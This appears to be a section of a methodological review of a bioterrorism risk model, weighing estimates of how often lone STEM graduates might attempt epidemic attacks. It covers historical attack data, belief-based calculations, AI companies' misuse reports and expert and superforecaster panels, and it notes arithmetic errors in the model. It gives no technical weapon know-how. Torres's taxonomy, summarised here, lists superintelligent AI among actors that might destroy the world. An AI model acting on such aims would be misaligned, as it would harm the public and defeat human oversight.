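Righetti's figure of 21 million STEM graduates gives 630 million person-years over 30 years. If none of these graduates made a serious attempt at an epidemic attack, and any attempt would have become public, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 in 630 million, or about 0.005 per million a year. Righetti's central estimate for STEM graduates is 0.03 per million, six times higher. At that rate there should have been about 19 attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 million.

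The comparison changes greatly if most attempts stay hidden. If only one in 30 becomes public, roughly the ratio specialists suggested for ricin, the 630 million person-years count as only 21 million. The upper bound rises to 1 in 7 million, well above Righetti's estimate. The expected number of public attempts falls from 19 to 0.6, and the chance of seeing none is about 53%. The absence of known cases therefore can't rule out Righetti's rate unless we know roughly how many attempts go unrecorded.

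The rule of three gives only an upper bound. To get a central estimate, a modeller also needs a prior, a probability distribution for the rate based on other evidence. Suppose data on similar violence suggest an average rate of 1 in 100 million a year. The modeller might then use an exponential distribution with that average, in which lower rates are more likely than higher ones. This prior's 95% upper bound is 1 in 33 million. Combining it with a record of no events in *N* person-years gives another exponential distribution, with an average rate of 1/(100 million + *N*).

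| Attempts that become public | Effective person-years | Upper bound without the prior | Average rate with the prior | Upper bound with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 630 million | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 730 million | 1 in 240 million |
| One in 30 | 21 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 121 million | 1 in 40 million |

The record lowers the estimated average to about a seventh of its starting value if every attempt becomes public, but only to about five-sixths if one in 30 does. In the second case, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. The next section examines the comparisons modellers use to choose a prior.

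Both calculations probably overstate the amount of evidence. There were fewer STEM graduates 30 years ago than now, so the true number of person-years is below 630 million. If attempts cluster in time, a quiet period is also weaker evidence of a low long-term rate.

### Why a few attacks dominate expected deaths

Records of past attacks also include how many people each one killed. Most terrorist attacks kill few people, but a small number kill very many (a heavy-tailed distribution). Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, studied more than 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest event. Clauset and Woodard estimated that the chance of at least one attack of that size during the period had been between 11% and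 35%, so such an attack was not extremely unlikely given the pattern of smaller ones.

Their model treats the deadliest attacks as following a power law. With an exponent of about 2.4, close to their estimate, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. In the long run, the deadliest 1% of the attacks that follow this curve would cause about 27% of the deaths, and the deadliest 10% would cause about half.

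An average from a short record can be badly wrong under such a distribution. It will be too low if the record contains none of the largest attacks, and one very large attack can raise it sharply. A modeller also has to decide how far the curve extends. Data on bombings and shootings can't show whether the same curve would apply to a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped.

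Past attacks provide little evidence for this part of a biological model. The 284 attacks in the CBRN database killed at least 546 people over 35 years, or about 16 a year and two per attack. But Righetti's baseline inputs imply 3,750 deaths a year, all from a kind of attack that has never happened.

Righetti therefore bases the death toll on natural epidemics. Their sizes also have a heavy tail, although above about a million deaths, epidemics become rarer more quickly as size increases. Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average for outbreaks ranging from the size of Ebola to slightly smaller than COVID-19.

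### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, is the best-known case of a group that had money, scientists and the intent to kill on a large scale. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, adjusted for inflation, from a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. By comparison, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September. Aum's attempts at biological attacks failed, and its best-known chemical attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people.

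Sceptics of bioterrorism take this as evidence that money and intent are not enough. If a rich organisation with its own scientists couldn't do it, a lone graduate seems unlikely to. But Aum was working in the 1990s, and some of the people Righetti consulted thought the cult might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been available. The case is strong evidence that the work was difficult then, but much weaker evidence about how difficult it is now, or would be with help from a capable AI system.

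Aum also shows how much a count depends on what is being counted. Japan has 27 of the attacks in the CBRN database, more than any country except the United States and Iraq, and Binder attributes the surge of the early 1990s to the cult. Aum therefore adds many data points to a count of attacks, but only one to a count of groups that chose to pursue mass killing. Righetti models only lone actors, so Aum, the clearest historical example of intent, falls outside the model's population.

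The cult's failed biological attacks also went largely unnoticed until the subway attack led to mass arrests and investigators uncovered them. If Aum had disbanded in 1994, the databases might contain little sign of its biological programme.

### Misuse reports from AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish reports on misuse of their models. These mostly describe selected cases in which a company found and banned malicious users, often for fraud, hacking or influence campaigns. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* described a criminal operation that used the company's Claude model against at least 17 organisations.

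These figures are hard to turn into a number of attackers. A network can contain many people, one person can open several accounts, and a single operation can have many victims. The reports also generally lack a matching denominator, such as how many people a company monitored and for how long. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

Even a complete report would cover only one company's services, not rival systems or open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers. The company can also miss people who ask for help with ordinary-looking parts of a larger plan. Malicious users who know about the monitoring have a reason to go elsewhere, so the users a company catches may be less careful than those it misses.

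For rare crimes, most flagged accounts are likely to be false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are seriously planning a biological attack, and an automated filter catches nine of the ten but also flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. The filter would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged accounts would belong to a plotter. The users flagged by mistake could include students, novelists, biologists and people testing the safeguards.

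Human review could remove many of these accounts, but a conversation rarely shows whether someone would do a month of practical work. How alarming a question is may not distinguish a committed attacker from someone who is curious. To use flagged accounts as evidence of intent, a modeller would need to know what happened next, such as how many cases a company referred to the police and how many involved money, equipment or other preparations.

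Company records could still fill a gap in the terrorism databases by including people who considered an attack and gave up before anyone else noticed. But after a company refuses a request and closes the account, it usually can't tell whether the person lost interest or continued somewhere else.

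## How is intent estimated when the attack has never happened?

Public records may contain no case of a lone graduate trying to start an epidemic, so a modeller has to use similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class, to estimate how often people would try. Righetti uses three reference classes: attempts to obtain CBRN weapons, other kinds of rare violence, and violence by people with extreme beliefs. The central estimates in the report's appendix range from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 billion per person-year. The model's intent rate for STEM graduates, 1 in 33 million, is higher than all of them.

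### Attempts to obtain CBRN weapons

The closest comparison is with the 13 cases in START's CBRN database in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. Education is unknown for about half of the people, and at least half of the rest had an undergraduate education or more. Righetti therefore counts half of the 13 cases and divides by 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years:

13 × 0.5 ÷ (21 million × 30) = 6.5 ÷ 630 million ≈ 1 in 100 million per person-year

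This is 0.01 per million a year. With so few cases, chance alone could make the rate wrong by about a factor of two in either direction, but the choice of whom to count matters more. Many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, so counting them makes the rate too high. Some plots never became public, and missing them makes it too low. Righetti thinks these errors mostly cancel out.

The calculation also compares two different groups, because the 6.5 plotters could have studied any subject while the 21 million people all have STEM degrees. About a fifth of new American graduates have STEM degrees, according to Righetti's figures. If the same share of plotters did, there would be 1.4 cases instead of 6.5, and the rate would be about 1 in 450 million. The plotters' share is probably higher, since people with scientific training seem more likely to choose a biological weapon.

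Rose Hadshar used case histories to judge which organisations would have pursued an epidemic weapon if the biology had been feasible. Hadshar found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Righetti converted these into about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, or 1 in 450 million per person-year, and treated this as a minimum because the data miss early-stage plots. But several of these organisations are far too large to count as lone actors, so their history is weak evidence about what individuals would do.

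### Other kinds of violence

Some other rare crimes have better records. The next table shows the rates that Righetti calculates from them.

| Event | Number | People who could have done it | Rate per person-year | Per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 175 million US adults, on average | 1 in 400 million | 0.0025 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 in 1970–2024 | 333,000 pilots | 1 in 3 million | 0.3 |
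| US mass shootings | 845 in 1976–2018 | 250 million US adults | 1 in 12 million | 0.08 |
| US mass shootings in public | 158 in 1976–2018 | 250 million US adults | 1 in 66 million | 0.015 |
| US serial killers, 1980s | 768 | 250 million US adults | 1 in 3 million | 0.3 |
| US serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 250 million US adults | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |

The serial-killer rates are calculated by treating each number as a ten-year total. Both the serial-killer and mass-shooting rates are somewhat too low for the earlier years, because the United States had fewer than 250 million adults then.

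Righetti adjusts most of these rates downwards, expecting epidemic attempts to be more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides or mass shootings. The resulting upper limit depends heavily on which rate is adjusted. A tenth of the pilot rate is 1 in 30 million, while a tenth of the rate for public mass shootings is 1 in 660 million. American rates may also be too high for the rest of the world. Righetti cites research that puts the US rate of mass shootings at four to six times the rate elsewhere.

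These crimes also take different amounts of effort. A pilot already has the means to kill hundreds of people and does not need a month to prepare. The pilot rate therefore measures how often people misuse a deadly capability they already have, not how often people set out to acquire one.

Righetti does not reduce the rate of presidential assassination plots in this way and treats it as close to a best guess for epidemic terrorism. The wish to cause an epidemic is probably rarer than the wish to kill a leader, but killing one particular person is also a very specific aim. The list of assassination plots comes from Wikipedia and may omit some that took a month of work.

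### Who might want mass death?

The belief-based estimate starts from the philosopher Émile Torres's work on who would destroy the world if they could. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) divides such actors into five types: superintelligent AI, people with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) adds some negative utilitarians, who believe that morality requires minimising suffering and might conclude that nobody should exist. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists similar motives, along with revenge for past atrocities, a wish for AI to replace humans, and a desire for power over others. It describes scenarios but doesn't estimate how many people have these motives.

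Torres (2023) argues in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* that a person who wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Few people meet both conditions, and Torres found no notable religious group that did. Torres therefore separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, and causing extinction. Many of the people and groups Torres considers have only one of these as their ultimate goal.

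Even these aims are more extreme than the model requires. Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths as an epidemic, and someone could want that many deaths without wanting to end civilisation.

The examples in *Agential Risks* show how much these people differ.

| Case | Type | What they did or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, 1999 | Idiosyncratic | Killed 13 people at their school; their failed bombs could have killed 488 |
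| Marvin Heemeyer, 2004 | Idiosyncratic | Destroyed buildings with an armoured bulldozer; killed only himself |
| James Lee, 2010 | Ecoterrorist | Took hostages; wanted people to stop having children |
| Ted Kaczynski | Ecoterrorist | Sent bombs; wanted industrial society to collapse |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Religious | Attacked the Tokyo subway; wanted to start an apocalyptic war |
| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | Religious | 39 members killed themselves |

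Torres asks who would have pressed a "doomsday button", and thinks Harris, Klebold, Lee and Kaczynski probably would have. But pressing a button takes no effort, and Righetti distinguishes people who would press one from those who would work for a month to build a weapon. The button test may also misclassify someone like Heemeyer, who, according to some residents, made an effort not to hurt anyone.

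Righetti considers only about three of the 15 case studies in a later article by Torres to be close comparisons: Kaczynski, Harris, and Seiichi Endo, who worked on biological weapons for Aum. Righetti adds Bruce Ivins, the scientist suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, and guesses from these cases that between 0.5 and 3 STEM graduates would pursue epidemic terrorism in a 20-year generation. Dividing by 21 million people and by 20 years gives an annual rate per person between about 1 in 800 million and 1 in 140 million.

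None of the four closely matches the model's attackers. Endo belonged to a group that the model excludes, and Harris was still at school. Kaczynski was a lone actor with the right education, but Torres notes that he did not intend his bombings to bring about the collapse he wanted. Ivins had the skills, but Righetti suggests that his motive was to win political support for his vaccine research. The cases show that some people want destruction on a huge scale and that some skilled people misuse biology, but none is a clear example of a lone graduate who did both.

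### From extreme beliefs to attempts

Righetti's belief-based calculation starts with the number of Americans whose beliefs involve apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity or radical environmentalism. It multiplies that number by the share who support violence, the share of supporters who act each year, and the share of those acting who would choose an epidemic. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the low and high assumptions (the square root of their product).

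| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 210 million Americans with a relevant belief | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| Share who support an extreme version | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Extra multiplier for extremism | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share who act each year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share who would choose an epidemic | 10% | 22% | 50% |

With the middle values, about 330,000 people hold a relevant belief and 27,000 support an extreme version of it. Of these, an average of 0.44 people per year act and 0.1 per year attempt an epidemic attack. One attempt every ten years among 210 million people is an annual rate of 1 in 2.1 billion. Righetti's simulation has the same median, with a 90% interval from 1 in 38 billion to 1 in 120 million.

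The mean is higher, at 0.46 attempts a year, or 1 in 460 million. A modeller calculating expected harm needs this average rate rather than the mean of 9.8 billion person-years per attempt that Righetti's table also gives. The second figure seems to imply a much lower rate because it averages the waiting times, which gives the simulated rounds with the lowest rates the most influence.

Righetti uses other causes to estimate what share of supporters act. Among American jihadists, Righetti estimates that there are about 185,000 supporters of suicide bombing, of whom 29 a year joined a foreign terrorist group, or about 1 in 6,000. The rate is 1 in 115,000 for attacks in the United States. For the American far right, it is 1 in 22,000 for attacks and plots and 1 in 650,000 for killings. For British environmental activists, it is about 1 in 800 for criminal charges and 1 in 4.6 million for killings.

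Righetti's range of 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600,000 therefore combines very different acts. Joining a terrorist group or planning an attack is closer to the model's month of serious work than carrying out a killing is. Using only the jihadist recruits and the far-right attacks and plots would give a middle value of about 1 in 12,000 and raise the number of attempts fivefold, to one every two years, or about 1 in 400 million person-years.

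Righetti expects the belief-based method to underestimate the rate because it leaves out people without an ideology. Thomas Crooks, for example, tried to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 without a clear political motive. Some attackers may also decide on mass violence first and find a justification later.

### Why support for violence is hard to measure

Surveys can greatly overstate support for political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies had found support among 8% to 40% of Americans. The researchers instead asked people about specific violent acts. The median of their estimates was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in existing estimates, as quoted in *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*.

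The difference arose partly because the questions were vague, since people may imagine very different acts when a survey asks about "violence", and partly because some people answered carelessly. UCSB's *A Threat Reconsidered*, a university article about the study, explains that earlier surveys had no "I don't know" option and that researchers counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence. Someone who answered at random would therefore have an 80% chance of appearing to accept violence. If only 2% of people truly accepted it but one in ten answered at random, nearly 10% would appear to accept it.

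In a published reply, Kalmoe and Mason, whose surveys the paper had criticised, dispute parts of this work and argue that both sets of results show a link between violent views and party politics. A later study, described in IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), used AI to ask follow-up questions and also found much less support for violence than recent polls. In one of those polls, 24% of Americans thought violence was sometimes justified.

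Righetti takes the share of far-right Americans who consider political murder justified, about 2%, from Westwood and colleagues. The main text of the report cites the same study as an example of how many people act on extreme beliefs, but the study measured only approval. The corresponding 8% for American Muslims comes from ordinary opinion polls about suicide bombing, so the two shares may not be comparable.

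But a survey that overstates support for violence doesn't necessarily inflate the final estimate. Suppose a movement has a million members and ten of them attempt an attack each year. If a survey finds that 10% support violence, then one in 10,000 supporters attempts an attack each year. If the true figure is 2%, then one in 2,000 does. Multiplying each share by the matching rate gives the same result, one attempt per 100,000 members. Survey errors would largely cancel in Righetti's calculation too, if they were equally large for every group.

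Errors in estimating the size of groups with relevant beliefs do not cancel out. Righetti estimates these sizes by comparing the groups' online communities and related internet searches with those for mainstream movements, whose size is known from polls. The two measures can differ widely. Reddit forums for misanthropy are 5% to 12% as large as the main environmental forum, but internet searches for misanthropy are 2.4 times as common as those for environmentalism.

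Righetti uses these comparisons to estimate that 1 to 4 million Americans are misanthropic. Yet the final estimate for all three beliefs together is 450,000, with a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Righetti warns that the online figures include jokes and trolling, which could justify a lower number, but doesn't show how much lower it should be.

Forum membership is a weak measure of intent even without trolls. Members may just be curious, hostile to the forum's views or no longer active, and many are not American. The misanthropy figure also includes a forum for antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, which doesn't imply a wish to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out but, as Torres notes, rejects violence and coercion.

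The estimate also depends on how a belief is defined. Righetti estimates that at most 40,000 Americans belong to the apocalyptic group, but Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. That would be about 86 million of the 210 million people in the calculation, though almost none of them want to hasten the end of the world.

### Which rate does the evidence support?

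In the appendix, Righetti averages the estimates based on past incidents and on beliefs to get an overall rate of 1 in 1 billion, with a 90% interval of 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. Righetti says this means one attempt every 25 years among 20 million STEM graduates, but the correct figure is 50 years. The rates in the main text are much higher.

| Evidence | Appendix, per million a year | Main text, per million a year |
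|---|---|---|
| CBRN cases | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Presidential assassination plots | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| Beliefs | 0.0005 | More than 0.00002–0.01 |
| Overall rate | 0.001 (0.0002–0.02) | 0.03 for STEM graduates (0.003–0.3) |

The model's central rate for STEM graduates is 30 times the appendix's overall rate and above the upper end of that rate's 90% interval. At the model's rate of 0.03 per million, the world's 20 million STEM graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, compared with one every 50 years at the appendix's rate.

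Part of the difference may come from an arithmetic error. In the main text, Righetti gives the rate of assassination plots as about 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. But the 32 plots occurred over nearly 80 years, and 175 million adults accumulate about 14 billion person-years in that time. This gives the appendix's rate of about one plot per 400 million person-years. The main text's rate would also make epidemic attempts about as common as American mass shootings, but Righetti expects mass shootings to be more than ten times as common.

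Righetti worries that databases miss many attempts, but this doesn't justify the higher figure, because that figure describes publicly listed plots. Righetti may have meant the number of attempts per year, not the rate per person. The 32 plots amount to about 0.4 a year, and 0.4 epidemic attempts a year among 20 million STEM graduates would be 0.02 per million. That is close to the model's rate, but the report calculates it differently.

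The error may have affected the model. The rate of 0.03 per million is almost exactly the geometric mean of 0.01 from CBRN cases and 0.1 from assassination plots. Righetti doesn't say how the final rate was chosen, but if it was this way, correcting the assassination figure would lower the final rate to 0.005 per million, or 1 in 200 million.

The main text also gives a rate for CBRN cases that doesn't match its inputs. Righetti assumes two relevant cases in 30 years and writes this as 2 per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 21 million people over 30 years is 630 million person-years, so two cases would give only about 0.003 per million. In the appendix, Righetti gets 0.01 by counting 6.5 cases.

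Hidden attempts are the best justification for a higher rate than the appendix's. Multiplying 1 in 1 billion by 30, the ratio specialists suggested for hidden ricin plots, gives almost exactly the model's rate. However, Righetti doesn't apply such a multiplier, and the ratio concerns one toxin in one country. The appendix already makes some allowance for unrecorded cases.

The idea that STEM graduates are more dangerous than the average person is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Righetti applies the appendix's rate to STEM graduates too, and the model's rate for people without STEM degrees, 0.01 per million, is still ten times higher than the appendix's rate. Forecasters gave higher rates than those based on the reference classes, but Righetti gave the forecasts less weight. The appendix also mentions plans to collect more forecasts, so parts of it may be older than the main text.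 A later change of mind would explain the gap, but readers would still need to know the reasons.

The rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, has even less direct support, since Righetti has no separate reference class for them. The historical record can't confirm or rule out this rate because there are so few biology PhDs. If there had been 150,000 throughout the past 30 years, the model would predict about 1.4 attempts over those 4.5 million person-years. The chance of seeing none would be about 26%, even if every attempt became public.

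### How strong is the case for low intent?

Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare, although several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible. That rate is closer to the appendix's one attempt every 50 years than to the model's 0.6 attempts a year, at least if the model's rate applies to all STEM graduates.

One reason to expect low intent is that most terrorists want to change the world, not destroy it. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. This is a good reason to think that few terrorists want human extinction, but a weaker reason to think that few want to kill 10,000 people, since nearly everyone would still be alive.

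Bombings are also an easier way to get publicity, but a new kind of attack could attract more attention because it is new. Righetti also notes that many terrorists are poor strategists. This may make them less likely to succeed in pursuing a difficult weapon, but also means they won't necessarily reject one that doesn't serve their cause.

The risk of killing their own supporters seems to affect terrorists' decisions, since al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Lone actors may care less about this risk because they have fewer allies to protect. Righetti quotes members of radical environmentalist communities who would welcome a disease that reduced the human population, though saying so is much easier than building a weapon.

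Some groups also expect their own members to survive. Aum wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a website on unconventional conflict, and its leader expected to emerge from the ruins as a new Christ. Islamic State seems to fit both sides of the argument. Torres lists it among apocalyptic movements in one 2016 article but argues in the other that destroying the world would defeat the group's aim of ruling the Middle East.

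Difficulty discourages people as well, and lone actors usually choose simple plots. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September attacks because of its scale and complexity, but eventually went ahead. This shows that an organisation can overcome its doubts about an unprecedented attack. It is weaker evidence about lone actors, who have no organisation to provide money, training or encouragement.

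Intent can also change faster than a long-term average suggests. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no direct connection to a group carried out about half of them. Media coverage of a new virus or a first attack could inspire several attempts at once. So far there is little sign that COVID-19 had this effect on al-Qaeda or Islamic State, but Righetti cautions that lone actors might respond differently.

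## What do expert and forecaster panels say, and how good are their answers?

Past cases and comparisons leave the intent rate very uncertain, so modellers also use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. Studies of biological risk often include superforecasters too, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate probability forecasts. They are useful because someone can know a lot about viruses and still be poor at assigning probabilities.

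In the largest study of this kind on AI and biological weapons, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 hypothetical findings about what AI could do in early 2026.

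| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar. The safeguards include protection against users who try to get around a model's restrictions, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated, without testing them, that these safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

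The experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. This is surprising, because helping people make a virus is much more direct evidence of danger. The gap may be noise, since only 46 experts took part. The experts may also have thought that a high-scoring AI system would help skilled attackers, whom a trial with non-experts wouldn't cover.

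FRI's error bars show how precisely the survey measures the median. The experts' individual answers varied much more widely than those bars. Righetti reports that their estimates of the chance that an attacker would succeed in the laboratory spanned several orders of magnitude, even without the most extreme answers.

### How many attempts do the answers imply?

The survey also asked participants to estimate what proportion of several groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, seriously intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti's appendix summarises the answers as about 1 in 100,000 for "experts" and 1 in 10 million for "non-experts". Righetti's main text gives the corresponding ranges for biology PhDs and STEM graduates, so these labels refer to the potential attackers, not the survey participants. Righetti calls the calculation behind the figures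 "hacky" and doesn't fully trust the results.

Multiplying these rates by Righetti's population estimates gives the number of attempts they imply.

| Class | People | Survey's intent rate | Attempts a year | Attempts a year at Righetti's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| STEM bachelors | 20 million | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 0.65 |

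Righetti also gives ranges for the survey's rates, from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million for experts and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million for non-experts. With these ranges, the total could be from 0.2 to 205 attempts a year.

The central figure of 3.5 attempts a year is hard to reconcile with the historical record. START's CBRN database has 13 relevant cases, or about 0.4 a year even if all of them count. Hidden attempts could explain part of the difference. If only one attempt in 30 became public, 3.5 attempts a year would produce about 3.5 public cases over 30 years, and the chance of seeing none would be 3%. But the rate may have been lower in the past, when fewer people had the relevant training.

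If the panel's 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic came entirely from the implied 3.5 attempts a year, about one attempt in 1,200 would have to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Other answers in the survey imply a higher success rate. The experts' median answers on perseverance and laboratory work imply that about 11% of attempts by PhDs and 1% of attempts by STEM graduates would succeed in the laboratory. The 3.5 attempts would then lead to about 0.19 laboratory successes a year. Applying Righetti's values for the remaining steps gives a 2.3% yearly chance of an epidemic, almost eight times the panel's figure.

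Part of the gap arises because Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. But this would explain the whole gap only if about one in eight such epidemics killed more than 100,000 people. The panel's 0.3% also includes epidemics caused by state programmes or laboratory accidents, which should raise it relative to Righetti's figure.

The panel rated attackers' practical abilities lower than Righetti did. The median expert gave STEM graduates about a 10% chance of obtaining the necessary materials. Using 10% as the practical success rate for both STEM graduates and biology PhDs lowers Righetti's estimate to 0.37%, close to the panel's 0.3%. The two answers are compatible if biology PhDs' chance of success is also about 10%, and if states and accidents add almost nothing to the risk.

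The medians can conflict even if every participant's answers are consistent, because the median for each question can come from a different person. One participant may expect many attempts but think nearly all would fail, while another may expect few attempts but think the attackers would be unusually able. Multiplying the medians can therefore produce a view that nobody holds. A better test would be to multiply each person's answers together before summarising the results.

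Righetti treats the survey's intent rates as an upper bound and suspects that some participants misread the question.

### The panel that reviewed Righetti's model

Righetti also recruited six experts and five superforecasters to review the biological model in March and April 2025. Each expert received $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours' work. Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach but had published differing views. FRI recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its own survey, and Righetti did not know their views in advance.

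The reviewers read a draft of the report and gave a low and a high value for each input. They used an online version of the model to see what these values implied, and could give a different overall estimate if they found its result unconvincing. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they could revise their own. This resembles the Delphi method, which Murray and colleagues used for their cyber models.

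| Estimate | Righetti | All reviewers (median) | Experts only (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, main AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths a year, main AI scenario | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The medians are close to Righetti's estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read those estimates and the reasoning behind them. People tend to stay near a number they have already seen (anchoring). The reviewers also gave quick first estimates before reading the evidence for each input, and comparing these with their final answers would be one way to measure how much the draft influenced them.

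The two panels are not independent of each other either. Righetti co-authored the FRI study (Williams et al.), and the five superforecasters had taken part in it. However, Righetti says the model's 0.15% came before any knowledge of the FRI panel's 0.3%, so the similarity of those two figures is somewhat better evidence.

Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and for some inputs their 90% intervals did not overlap. The median superforecaster put the number of actors in the "others" class at 60 to 250 million, compared with Righetti's 100 to 400 million. The superforecasters' estimates of intent were higher than Righetti's for every class. Their range for STEM graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million a year, about three times Righetti's. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1 in 10 million, the same as the FRI survey's rate for non-experts, so the superforecasters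 did not lower their estimate to match Righetti's after reading it.

The reviewers' comments show why they disagreed about intent. Four thought people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two disagreed. One reviewer thought COVID-19 would put people off biological weapons. Another thought cuts to American science funding could make radicalisation more likely. A third rejected the idea that PhDs were 30 times more likely to try than people without STEM degrees. None of these arguments comes with a number, so each reviewer had to decide how much each argument should change the rate.

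In the AI scenario, the experts' median chance of an epidemic triples, but their median number of deaths rises by only 40%. Dividing deaths by the chance of an epidemic gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic at baseline and 1.2 million with AI, as if AI made epidemics about half as deadly. Again, the likely explanation is that the two medians can come from different experts.

### Earlier forecasts of mass-casualty attacks

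Experts have been making forecasts of this kind for at least 20 years, so some of them can be checked. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely attacks with weapons of mass destruction were over the next five and ten years. AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005) reports 85 respondents. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) quotes average ten-year estimates of 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 32.6% for a biological one, 30.5% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one, which would spread radioactive material.

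No major nuclear, biological or radiological attack took place in those ten years. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but it fulfils the chemical forecast only if the forecast covered attacks in a civil war.

The quiet decade is weaker evidence against the survey than it seems. If the three averages were correct and the events independent, there was about a 29% chance that none would happen (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.6). A forecaster who gave each event a 5% chance would have put this at 86%. The quiet decade therefore favours the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of three, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, said after four quiet years that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to hold, but a 25% forecast implies a 75% chance that nothing happens.

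Some respondents may not have thought carefully about the probabilities they gave. Johns Hopkins APL found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%, and people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. At least one later paper also misreported the figures. Johns Hopkins APL quotes it describing them as the risk of an attack on the United States, although the survey asked about attacks anywhere in the world.

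Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to check. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). No such attack caused mass casualties in that period. But the warning, as quoted, gave no minimum number of deaths, so on a loose reading a poisoned letter would count.

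The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, was a more careful exercise. Bridget Williams, who also led the 2025 study, reports its biological results in a post with FRI, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The superforecasters and biological experts nearly agreed about natural diseases. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that a natural pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 1%, and the biological experts' was 0.85%.

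They disagreed far more about extinction. The biological experts gave a combined chance of 1.01% that natural or engineered pathogens would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven biological experts answered the final survey. FRI had also recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so its experts may have been more worried than most.

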